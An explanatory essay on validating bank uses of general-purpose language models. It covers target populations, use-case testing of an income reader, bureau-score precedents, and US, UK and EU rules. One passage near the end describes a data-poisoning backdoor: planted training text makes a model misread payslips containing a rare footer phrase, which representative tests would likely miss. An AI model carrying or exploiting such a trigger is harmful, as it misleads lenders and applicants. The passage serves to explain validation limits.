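It is hard to say whose outcomes would count for a general-purpose model, whereas a bank that lends to some refused applicants at random at least knows whose outcomes it was missing. Suppose the imaginary bank licenses a large language model from an outside provider and gives it to its staff. Loan officers use it to draft credit memos, the reports on a business borrower that a committee reads before approving a loan. The complaints team uses it to summarise customers' phone calls, and programmers use it to write code. The validator, following the usual template, then has to judge whether the development sample represents the target population.

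One view is that the validator should drop the check because it has no meaning for a general-purpose model. Banks use these models for ordinary tasks. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists call summaries and chatbots that gather research for credit memos among them. *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, a feature on the trade news site Risk.net, adds writing emails and predicting which trades will fail to settle.

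### The argument in steps

1. The check compares a sample of past cases, each with a stated outcome, with the population of cases the model will judge.
2. A language model's training text is not a sample of such cases. The provider gathered web pages, books and code, and none of them came with a result like "repaid" or "defaulted".
3. The provider chose no particular task for the model, so it fixed no outcome for the bank to predict and no group of people to predict it for. The inputs are whatever users later type.
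4. The validator therefore has no Q to compare with the training text, which can neither match the target population nor fail to match it.

Somebody might object to step 2 that the training text does have an outcome, namely the next word. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, describes the training goal as forecasting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across the broadest possible range of contexts. In symbols, the provider chooses the model m to make this quantity small:

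$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[-\ln m(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here x is a passage from the training text, y is the token that came next, and m(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that token. P is well defined, and the provider can estimate the loss on text it held back from training. But the result measures how well the model continues documents like those in its training text, while the bank wants to know whether a memo states the borrower's debts correctly.

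The weighting formula for a scorecard corrects only for a different mix of cases, so it can't convert the model's error on its training text into its error on the bank's task. Those two also differ in the error measure and in the relation between input and outcome. For example, in the training text, the words "the company's total debt is" are followed by whatever some author wrote about some other company, while the right answer for the bank is the figure in the borrower's accounts.

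A close match might not even be desirable. Breeden points out that the training text includes a lot that falls short of banks' standards, so banks expect language models to do better than the data they learned from. Scorecard builders want past borrowers to behave like future ones, but banks want their credit memos to be more reliable than the average financial article on the web.

### Filling in the validator's template

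The validator could still try to complete the template, using the matters that European banks compare for a ranking model and for default rates.

| Matter to compare | Scorecard | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unsecured two-year loans of up to $5,000 | Any text that staff can paste in |
| Outcome | 90 days behind within 18 months | The next token in training; a sound memo, a complete summary or working code in use |
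| Mix of characteristics | Shares of applicants by income, job and debts | No agreed list of characteristics |
| Conditions | The economy and lending policy in 2024 and 2027 | Whatever prevailed when each author wrote |

The scope entry is already a problem, because a licence that lets staff type anything leaves the validator with no single intended use. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* describes conceptual soundness as the alignment of the data and the model with the intended use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list the lack of a single intended use as a separate risk, because staff can use the same model for purposes nobody approved.

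Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose different outcome measures for different tasks. A summary should capture the key points, misrepresent nothing and read well, while an answer based on retrieved documents should contain only facts those documents support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the scoring rule in the distribution on which people evaluate a language model. For example, a fluent summary of a complaint call that omits the customer's threat to sue scores well for style and badly for completeness. Two validators who use the same calls but different scoring rules are therefore testing against different targets.

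A scorecard's outcome definition can change too, but its builders can then recount the outcomes from the payment records. This isn't possible for memos, because the general-purpose model's training text contains no memo outcomes.

The mix of characteristics is even harder to check. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) note in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that text lacks the explicit features of structured data and that nobody knows its true distribution. A validator could sort text into bands by length, language or topic and calculate a PSI for each characteristic, but would have no reason to choose those characteristics over any others. For the scorecard, the validator includes income because it helps predict default. A general-purpose model has no such outcome, so the validator can't tell which differences affect performance.

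The conditions entry has the same problem. A recession can make a default forecast wrong without affecting whether code runs, and a new version of a programming library can break the code without affecting a complaint summary.

### Four candidate populations

The easiest Q to supply is the public web, and the training text would probably resemble it fairly closely, since much of the text came from there. But *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) warns that researchers may call part of a dataset representative because it resembles the whole dataset, which leaves open whether the whole resembles anything outside. The loan officers aren't asking the model to continue web pages, so a match with the web would not cover their actual requests.

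Somebody concerned about fairness might instead compare the people who wrote the training text with the bank's customers or the world's population. That comparison can be useful, and it can be measured. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which 45% of ImageNet photographs came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A similar imbalance among authors could affect how a language model writes about people. But the bank uses its model to write memos about loan applicants, who may never have published anything. The quality of a memo about a bakery, for example, depends on whether the model reads the bakery's accounts correctly.

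The comparison also requires choosing which facts about people to match. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a committee that tries to assemble a congress of the whole world but can't decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Chasalow and Levy call a match on every variable at once the "universal representativeness ideal" and reject it as impossible, partly because it would have to include every combination of variables.

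A target population of all the prompts people send to the model would at least consist of the inputs it receives in use. Seegmiller and Preum studied WildChat, a collection of a million queries from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They compared sets of 1,000 English prompts using MAUVE, a measure of how much two bodies of text overlap, where a score near 0 means very little overlap. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, but prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05. The population of all prompts therefore mixes groups that have little in common, in proportions that change with who is using the service. Prompts from a bank's loan officers would be a tiny part of the mix, so the model could do well overall and badly on credit memos.

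The bank could narrow the population to the requests of its own staff. Suppose they send 1,000 a day, and the model makes a serious error in 2% of the 700 requests for code, 5% of the 200 for call summaries and 20% of the 100 for memos. The overall error rate is 4.4%. If requests for memos rise to 400 a day and those for code fall to 400, the overall rate rises to 9.8%, although the rate for each type of request is unchanged.

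Neither figure is much use, because an error can mean a program that crashes, a complaint nobody follows up or a loan approved on the wrong debt amount. Raji and colleagues quote a similar objection from the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. The validator could separate the memos, calls and code, but would then describe three target populations that the bank had chosen, not a target population for the model as a whole.

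The training text probably contains little that resembles even the bank's own requests, because credit files and customers' calls are private. In the weighting formula, p(x) would therefore be close to zero for most of the target population, whereas for the scorecard it was close to zero only for students and a few others.

### More than one set of training data

It is also unclear which training data the validator should treat as the development sample. After training a model on broad text, providers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, and often on people's judgements of its responses.

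The data used in later training can matter a great deal. Seegmiller and Preum took three fairly small language models and kept the original training of each fixed. They trained one copy further on prompts and answers from one period, group of users or place, and gave another copy the same amount of training on data that included the test setting. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts from that setting. Across 192 settings, the copy trained without data from the test setting lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and it lost 88% when the test prompts came from a different group of users.

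Seegmiller and Preum call this a large drop in performance, but a lost comparison doesn't show how much worse an answer was. Even two equally good copies would each lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. Still, the copies shared all their original training text, so a validator who compared only that text with the bank's requests would have rated them equally suitable.

The bank rarely gets to see either kind of data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers on what they disclose and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the companies and criteria were new, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean every developer became more secretive. Training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on this scale, so access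 alone might not help much.

Secrecy is a weaker reason to abandon the check than the four steps are. A provider could end the secrecy by publishing all its training data, and some smaller developers do publish theirs. The validator would then know P in detail but would still have no Q to compare it with.

### An absent target and a shifted one

Researchers who study how models cope with unfamiliar inputs usually speak of distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution:

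$$p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$$

The definition needs two distributions, and so does its special case, covariate shift. If the scorecard's applicants in 2027 are more often self-employed than its borrowers in 2024, the target has shifted, and the validator can measure the difference, reweight the loans or ask for a newer sample. But if nobody has said what the model is for, the distribution on the right-hand side of the inequality is undefined, and a validator who reports "severe covariate shift" is claiming to have measured a difference from an unspecified distribution.

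Theories of general-purpose models do include a distribution, Q, to which the model is applied after training. *Contextures* (2025) considers a model trained on one distribution, P, and applied to another, Q, under the same two conditions as the scorecard's weighting formula. But Q depends on the task to which someone applies the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise attaches Q to the "downstream" deployment. These theories are therefore compatible with the view that the model has no target of its own, and they don't help a validator who has to fill in the template before anyone has picked a task.

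Models other than language models can also lack a target population. A bank that bought a generic credit score without deciding which loans to use it for would have no target population for the score. But the bank would know what outcome the score predicts, which would make the population easier to define later.

### Who argues this, and about what

Raji and colleagues come closest to this argument, but they write about benchmarks, the shared tests that researchers use to compare models. They examined ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to about nine, largely for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues compare such tests to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything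 Else" that leads outside. They conclude that no dataset can stand for general ability, and they want tests of specific, well-defined tasks. They don't claim that a bank can't validate a model or that training data need no review.

Their conclusion is also narrower than a claim that test populations can never be defined. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how researchers choose the items in language-model benchmarks, covering 445 articles from 2018 to 2024 according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). In 17.1% of cases the researchers defined a space of tasks and drew items from it at random, in 55.2% they at least partly defined a space and picked items from it deliberately, and in 12.3% they relied entirely on whatever data were easy to get. Although many researchers don't describe a population, they evidently can when they have a particular task in mind.

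Chasalow and Levy review the history of the word "representative" in statistics and politics and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". This is a reason to ask the bank "representative of what?", but it doesn't show that the bank has no answer.

In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net comment from May 2026, an unnamed head of AI at a large global bank says of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk executive at Citi, agrees in the same article that such models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But he wants banks to classify both the system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before use.

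These practitioners usually give a different reason, which is that the model's output is random. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* describes traditional validation as assuming that given inputs produce a stable and repeatable output. A summary of Sharma's research in the Journal of Operational Risk also attributes the difficulty to random output, and Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same question in two ways. Random output complicates testing, but it does not determine whether a model has a target population. A scorecard would still have one if a small random number were added to every score, and making a language model always answer the same prompt the same way would not give it one.

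Breeden comes closer to this view, writing that generative AI "was not designed to solve a specific problem". *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, also comes closer, calling full validation impossible partly because users' ingenuity determines what the model does. Neither denies that a target population exists. The four-step argument combines their point that the model has no specific task with Chasalow and Levy's demand for a stated population, and it claims more than any of these writers do.

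### Every model in use has some inputs

An obvious objection is that the bank's staff will send the model requests. At the end of 2027, the bank could list every request from that year, and the list would be a sample from the model's deployment distribution, the mix of inputs it receives in use. Seegmiller and Preum treat prompts this way, writing P for the prompts used in training and Q for those that arrive after launch. The claim that no Q exists is therefore false for any model that people use.

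Defenders of the view can reply that the validator needs to know Q before launch, and that Q depends on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the second point about interactive language models, whose behaviour affects the data they later receive. For example, a loan officer's second question depends on the model's answer to the first. Over months, staff send the model more of the work it does well and stop sending the rest.

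Suppose the bank compares two models for credit memos. Model A makes serious errors in 4% of routine memos and 20% of difficult ones, while model B makes them in 2% and 14%. The loan officers don't much trust A, so only 20% of the memos they give it are difficult. They trust B more, so half of the memos they give it are difficult.

| | Share of difficult memos | Error rate in use | Error rate on A's mix of memos |
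|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Model B | 50% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

B is better than A at both kinds of memo but makes more errors in use, because people changed what they asked for in response to its quality. A validator who had tested B on A's requests would have predicted an error rate of 4.4%. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore compares the validator's job to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed classifier. Breeden also wants monitoring to take priority over validation before launch. One of Breeden's reasons is that language models keep learning from new data, but many models in use don't, because the provider doesn't change their internal settings between versions.

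This reply supports the argument less than it seems to, because a scorecard's target population also lies in the future and also depends on the model. A more generous cut-off attracts different applicants, and fraudsters change their methods when a bank blocks the old ones. Validators still make the comparison, using a forecast or recent applications in place of Q. They can do so because the bank controls the product and the application form, which limits how far the real applicants can differ from the forecast. An open text box doesn't limit use in this way, so the defensible version of step 4 is that, before launch, nobody can describe an unrestricted language model's target population well enough to compare anything with it.

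### A model that generalises may not need a matching sample

Supporters of language models might instead object that resemblance between training data and target population may matter much less than it does for a scorecard, because these models can summarise calls they have never seen and write programs nobody has written before. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) credits extensive training data with helping language models cope with shifts. It adds that performance can fall abruptly when the change is severe, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon, and credit memos contain a fair amount of jargon.

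The objection has force against a demand for matching proportions. Credit memos don't need to make up the same share of a provider's training text as they do of the bank's requests. But this shows only that a match is unnecessary, not that the idea of one is meaningless. It also leaves open whether the training text must contain at least something similar. There is evidence on that question from how often facts appear in training data.

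A bank that relies on generalisation also can't use the training sample as evidence that the model will work. A close match between the scorecard's sample and its target population gives the validator some reason for confidence before any new loan has an outcome, but confidence in the language model has to come from tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust because the test resembles its training data, then fail when the goal or the way people interact with it changes. For example, a high score on public finance questions is weak evidence of how well the model will handle memos based on a private company's untidy accounts. The bank has to test the model on such memos and decide which borrowers to include in the test.

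## The view that fixing the use restores a target population

A bank that decides which borrowers' memos to test is already choosing a target population. The second view is that the validator should build on that choice and validate the use case rather than the model. A use case is one defined task with stated inputs, outputs and users. Unlike "Staff may use the assistant", the statement "The model reads monthly income from the documents people upload when they apply for a small loan" describes a population, because the bank can count those documents, sort them and draw a sample.

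Fixing the use also changes what has to be representative. A validator compares a scorecard's development sample with its applicants because the outcomes take 18 months to arrive. A person can check a payslip in a few minutes, so the validator can measure the model's errors on the target population directly. Write Q_u for the inputs in use u, m(x) for the model's output on input x, and ℓ_u for the rule that scores the output. The validator wants to know

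$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_u}\left[\,\ell_u(m(x),x)\,\right]$$

The definition of this quantity does not include p(x), the distribution of the training data. A random sample from Q_u estimates the quantity however strange the training text was, provided the vendor hasn't trained on the test documents. Only the test sample, and no longer the development sample, has to represent the target population.

This works less well when the right answer isn't known until later. If the bank asked the model to predict from a credit memo whether a firm would default, the validator would have to wait years for outcomes and would never see them for firms the bank refused to lend to.

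### The precedent of credit-bureau scores

Banks have long used scores that weren't built for a particular lender. A company such as FICO builds a score from credit files across the country, and lenders use it for cards, car loans and many other products. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its 2007 manual, FICO scores rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. But the vendor can't know who will apply to a given bank.

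In the appendix to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC told banks to show that the people whose data was used to build a purchased model resembled their own customers. It considered this particularly important for generic and bureau scores, because vendors build them partly on data from people outside a bank's normal customer base.

The FDIC added a check on results. A bureau publishes a chart of the odds of default at each score, and the FDIC expected the scores to rank borrowers correctly at most banks but the odds to differ from the chart. In its example, the chart gives 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, while the bank finds 5 in 20. The bank can keep using the score, but it needs its own chart. A language-model vendor's published accuracy on a public test is likewise a starting point that may be far off for a particular bank.

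Automated valuation models, which estimate what a house is worth, are a closer precedent in the same chapter. The FDIC wanted banks to test them by comparing a representative sample of valuations with actual sale prices. The test sample was to consist of properties typical of the area and type for which the bank uses the model.

One version of the precedent is in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) lets a lender use a scoring system obtained from somebody else. If the lender can't at first validate the system on its own credit experience, it must do so once it has enough. A system that fails is no longer considered statistically sound "for that creditor" but may still qualify for another, so validity depends on the lender as well as the score.

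The legal precedent is narrower than it looks, however. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* explains that the definition doesn't bind systems that ignore the applicant's age, and bureau scores ignore it. Some lenders also validated their models less often than supervisors wanted. Experian's *Study explores how frequently lenders validate credit scores* (2014) reports that only 40% of surveyed lenders did so annually, and that small lenders did so less often than large ones. Experian is a credit bureau and has an interest in lenders paying attention to validation, but the figure is a useful warning about any scheme that depends on each user doing its own tests.

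### What American supervisors have written

The American agencies have neither adopted nor rejected this view for generative AI. In a footnote to the April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An agentic model takes actions, such as sending a message or changing a record, as well as producing text. The agencies did not argue that such models lack a target population, so the exclusion isn't official support for that argument. They also left banks responsible for choosing suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

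Other accounts of the agencies' thinking are similar. American Banker's opinion piece attributes the lack of definitive guidance to the speed of progress. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note, quotes a list of difficulties with advanced AI that includes poor explainability, data poisoning and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving", but not a missing population. In April the OCC also announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

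On 4 November 2026 the OCC went further on its own, publishing a framework for its examiners in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC explains in a footnote that "super intelligence" covers the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. In another footnote, it describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

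The first of the framework's sixteen components is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before it deploys a system:

- what the system is and isn't designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and other systems it may use
- which actions it could take
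- when a person must review its work or suspend it

A validator with good answers to the first three questions could describe a target population. The framework also lists representativeness under data governance, along with data quality, lineage and access. The bank may consider data created in use, such as prompts and outputs, as well as data supplied to the system.

None of this binds banks. The OCC wrote the framework for examiners, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably still prepare an answer.

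State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have taken a similar approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

In *SS1/23*, its 2023 statement on model risk, Britain's PRA includes qualitative outputs in its definition of a model, while the American definition covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The PRA also wanted development data to represent the portfolio, products or customers for which the bank intends to use the model. British validators can therefore cite a text that links representativeness to use, but its requirement applies to the development data and is hard to meet with a vendor's language model.

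### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates the model from its use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Article 10's data requirements for high-risk systems make sense only after someone has stated the system's intended purpose. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of that purpose, and must reflect the place and setting of use as far as that purpose requires.

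Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. This category includes a scorecard for personal loans if the scorecard counts as an AI system under the Act. It doesn't include card-fraud models or models for loans to companies.

The income reader is a harder case. It supplies a number to the credit decision, but the Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, provided they don't profile people. The recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. A bank could plausibly claim the exemption if it asked the model to extract the income, but not if it asked whether the applicant seemed financially reliable.

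It is also unclear how much of Article 10 applies to a bank that builds a high-risk system on a vendor's model without training it further. For systems developed without training a model, only the testing data have to meet the standard. Supporters of the use-case view would like to apply this rule to the bank's system, but that system contains a model that someone trained.

Banks have some time to find out because an amending law has postponed Article 10, which was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and a table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among them.

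### A test of a model that reads income

Suppose the imaginary bank wants a language model to read gross monthly income from documents uploaded with applications for its $5,000 loans. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the correct figure by more than 5%. Two employees read each test document independently, and a third settles disagreements.

The target population is the documents that applicants will upload in 2027. As a stand-in, the validator uses the 5,000 applications from autumn 2026, each with one income document. The validator groups them by document type and language, because layout and vocabulary are the most likely causes of error. In practice the validator would use more groups, such as photographs and scans.

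Refused applicants belong in this test and are easy to include, because an employee can read their payslips as well as anyone else's, even though nobody knows how they would have repaid a loan. Including them removes the selection bias that reject inference tries to repair, although a smaller bias remains if people gave up because the website rejected their file.

To choose the sample sizes, the validator starts with the precision the bank needs in each group. To estimate an error rate near p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

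$$n \approx \frac{4\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

documents. The validator expects Spanish bank statements to be hardest, with errors in perhaps 15%, and wants to know the rate to within 6 percentage points. That takes about 142 documents, so each group gets at least 150. The bank can afford to check 1,000, and the validator gives the other 250 to the two largest groups.

| Documents | Share of applications | Tested | Errors | Error rate | Share × error rate |
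|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips, English | 60% | 350 | 7 | 2% | 1.2% |
| Payslips, Spanish | 10% | 150 | 6 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Bank statements, English | 15% | 200 | 12 | 6% | 0.9% |
| Bank statements, Spanish | 5% | 150 | 24 | 16% | 0.8% |
| Tax returns | 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 64 | | 4.3% |

The model misread 64 of the 1,000 documents, or 6.4%, but the test deliberately includes too many difficult ones. Weighting each group's rate by its share of applications gives 4.3%. With W for a group's share, p̂ for its error rate and n for the number tested, the standard error is

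$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}} \approx 0.61\%$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 3.1% to 5.5%. A sample in the real proportions would have given almost the same precision overall. It would have included only 50 Spanish statements, though, and 8 errors among 50 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 8% to 29%. With 24 errors among 150, the range is 11% to 23%.

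These intervals assume that the documents are independent, which payslips often aren't, because one employer's payslips share a layout. Suppose the 150 Spanish payslips come from 30 employers, five from each, and the correlation between errors on payslips from the same employer is 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 150 payslips give about as much precision as 50 independent ones. Drawing one payslip from each of 150 employers would be better, if there are that many.

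The average also doesn't show the size or direction of the errors. Reading $4,000 a month as $40,000 could get somebody a loan they can't repay, and reading it as $400 could get a good applicant refused. The validator should count such errors separately. It should also have the bank's clerks read the same documents, since 4.3% might be better or worse than the error rate of the present process.

The bank can then change the use instead of the model. If staff read the Spanish statements and the tax returns, the model handles the other 85% of documents and misreads about 2.9% of them (2.5%/0.85). A scorecard's builders can also narrow its scope, but here the bank does so with a rule that sends those two kinds of document to a different queue.

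### Models between a scorecard and a language model

Some general-purpose models still learn from the bank's own cases, and for those cases the old check remains useful.

TabPFN is a general-purpose model for tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they trained it on about 130 million artificial tables. A program invented random relations between columns and generated rows from them, and the model learned to predict hidden entries in one column from the rest of the table. To use it for credit, a bank supplies past loans with their outcomes, called the context, together with a new application. The model predicts the new outcome without any change to its internal settings. It approximates

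$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi$$

where x is the new application, y its outcome, D the context, and φ one possible relation between application and default. The artificial tables determine which relations the model considers plausible in advance, and the bank's loans determine which of them it favours.

The artificial tables contain no borrowers, so a PSI comparing them with the bank's applicants would be meaningless. But the context serves as a development sample. If it includes only approved loans from 2024, it has the same gaps as the scorecard's sample. The bank can, however, replace an outdated context in minutes without rebuilding the model.

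Choosing the context is also a sampling decision. Hollmann and colleagues designed the 2025 version for tables of up to 10,000 rows, so the bank would have to leave out half of its 20,000 loans, though later versions accept more. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 loans defaulted, and the bank keeps all the defaults and 9,000 of the 19,000 repaid loans. The default rate in the context is then 10% instead of 5%, so the predictions will be too high. If the model treats the context as an ordinary sample, the correction for thinned-out fraud data applies with β = 9/19, and it lowers a predicted default probability of 20% to about 10.6%.

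Hollmann and colleagues report that on classification tasks TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. The test rows came from the same tables as the context rows, so the result is evidence that TabPFN learns well from a representative sample, but not that it can work without one.

A transaction model is a different mixture. A bank first trains it on customers' payment histories without using any outcomes, for example by having it predict the next payment. The builders then train it further on a smaller set of cases with known outcomes, such as defaults or frauds. Stripe, the payments company mentioned earlier, announced in 2025 that it had trained such a model on tens of billions of transactions. It reported that the share of card-testing attacks it detected on large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. (In these attacks, fraudsters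 try stolen card numbers to find out which ones work.)

The validator of a transaction model can check both stages. The labelled cases need the full comparison, including the questions about refused applicants and blocked payments. The payment histories have no outcomes, but they describe identifiable customers, so the validator can compare those customers with the loan applicants. For instance, if 40% of applicants have no account at the bank, the model has no payment history for them, even if it learned from billions of transactions.

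| Model | Data from before the bank's task | Cases that need the old check |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | None | Past loans with outcomes |
| TabPFN | Artificial tables, with no population to compare | Loans supplied as context |
| Transaction model | Payment histories, which the bank can compare with those of applicants | Labelled loans or payments |
| Language model with the bank's examples | The vendor's training data | Example documents and answers |
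| Language model with instructions only | The vendor's training data | None, so the test sample carries the whole burden |

The last two rows can describe the same product. If the bank adds five worked examples to its instructions, all of them English payslips, it has supplied a tiny, lopsided development sample, which the validator should at least read.

### Assistants and agents

Fixing the use is easy for an income reader because the bank controls its inputs. It is much harder for what the Risk.net feature *Model risk in the age of generative AI* calls "multi-purpose bots". If staff can ask an assistant anything, a list of approved uses describes the requests the bank hopes they will make more than the population of requests the assistant will receive.

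The bank can check the list against the requests people send. Suppose 88% of a random sample of requests fit the approved uses, and the model makes serious errors on 4% of those. The other 12% fall outside the approved uses, and nobody has tested the model on them. The overall error rate is then between 3.5% and 15.5%, by the same arithmetic that gave a range for the refused applicants. The bank can narrow the range by testing the model on some of the other requests, or it can block them.

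The time required is also a fair complaint. If each document in the income test takes five minutes to read, one reading of all 1,000 takes about 83 hours. A bank with 200 uses would need over 16,000 hours, or nearly nine working years, before any second readings. It will have to test trivial uses much less thoroughly than dangerous ones. The OCC sensibly suggests ranking uses by the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy instead of technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

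Agents cause a deeper problem because the unit to sample is the complete task. If an agent handles a whole loan application by requesting missing documents, querying an employer and updating the file, a stored case can't show how the applicant would have answered a question that the agent asks but the bank's employee never did. The validator needs simulated applicants or a supervised trial, and has to defend the realism of either. Restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage it can do but doesn't make its tasks easier to sample. For agents with broad permissions, the use-case view is therefore more a reason to narrow the use than a way to validate it as it stands.

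### Uses that change

A model's use can also spread after approval. In 1997 the OCC warned against scoring applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000. It accepted that banks entering a new market often borrow an existing model as a second-best option. It wanted them to do a preliminary check that the two populations were compatible, then a fuller analysis before or soon after launch, for example within three months.

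The same approach works for the income reader, and the PSI becomes useful again. Suppose Spanish bank statements grow from 5% to 15% of documents while English payslips fall from 60% to 50%. The PSI across the five groups is about 0.13, enough to prompt an investigation under the usual rule. If the error rate within each group hasn't changed, the validator can reweight the existing results without new testing, which raises the expected error rate from 4.3% to 5.7%. But if applicants start uploading screenshots of their earnings from a delivery app, reweighting won't help because the test sample contains no such documents, and the validator has to collect some.

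When a vendor replaces the model with a new version, the shares in the table still hold because the documents are the same, but the error rates may change. The bank already has the correct answers for the 1,000 documents, so it can test the new version on them in an afternoon, whereas the scorecard's validator would need another 18 months of repayments. Developers who keep adjusting their instructions to do well on those documents will gradually make the test less reliable, so the bank should replace some of the documents each time. The test does not settle whether the results hold in live use.

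### The vendor's unexamined training data

Use-case validation does not examine the vendor's training data. Its supporters reply that lenders have never seen the full workings of a bureau score either, and have managed by checking its results.

The comparison is too favorable to language models, which lack a bureau score's single stated outcome and known kind of source record. Supervisors also didn't let banks rely on results alone. Besides the OCC's 1997 demand for a similar development population, the FDIC told examiners to be wary when a bank's only evidence for a model was the vendor's general acceptance in the industry. In the April 2026 guidance, supervisors remain interested in development data for the vendor models it covers, but concede that vendors may not share the data.

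A representative test is also poor at finding rare failures. An error that affects one document in 5,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000. The test is even worse at finding data poisoning, which is on the OCC's list of difficulties. An attacker could plant text in the training data so that the model misreads any payslip with a certain phrase in its footer, and would choose a phrase that honest applicants never use. A test sample that represents ordinary applicants more faithfully is therefore less likely to contain that phrase.

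Supporters can fairly answer that a validator who had the training data would also be unlikely to find the planted text among trillions of words. For the ordinary errors that make up most of the 4.3%, a good test is better evidence than any description of the training data. Such a description could still improve the test, because a validator who learned that the vendor's data included hardly any Spanish bank statements would know to test more than 150 of them.

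## The view that training data should be checked for coverage instead

A third view is that a validator can't compare a language model's training data with a target population but should still review the data. The validator would check whether they contain enough material for each language, country, product and period that matters to the bank. This is the coverage sense of "representative", in which gaps matter but proportions need not match the population's.

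The argument that a general-purpose model has no target population still partly applies to this view. The validator needs a list of the kinds of case that matter, and can't write one without knowing what the bank will use the model for. But listing the kinds of case is much easier than forecasting their proportions. The imaginary bank knows that it will receive Spanish payslips in 2027, even if it can't say whether they will make up 10% or 20% of the documents.

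### Amounts instead of proportions

A coverage review keeps the weighting formula's condition that no kind of case may be missing, and adds a minimum amount of each. If the training data contain N tokens, and a share p_k of them belongs to kind k, the validator wants

$$N\,p_k \ge m_k \quad \text{for every kind } k \text{ on the bank's list}$$

where m_k is the amount the model needs in order to handle that kind well. The target population's proportions don't appear. A share of 0.01% of the bank's 20,000 loans is two loans, which teach a scorecard nothing. The same share of ten trillion tokens is a billion tokens, about as much text as 10,000 books.

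*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) estimates that 41% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages widely used for training, is in English and 4.7% is in Spanish. Spanish payslips and bank statements make up 15% of our bank's income documents, so the proportions don't match. But if a vendor's ten trillion training tokens had the same mix as Common Crawl, about 470 billion of them would be Spanish.

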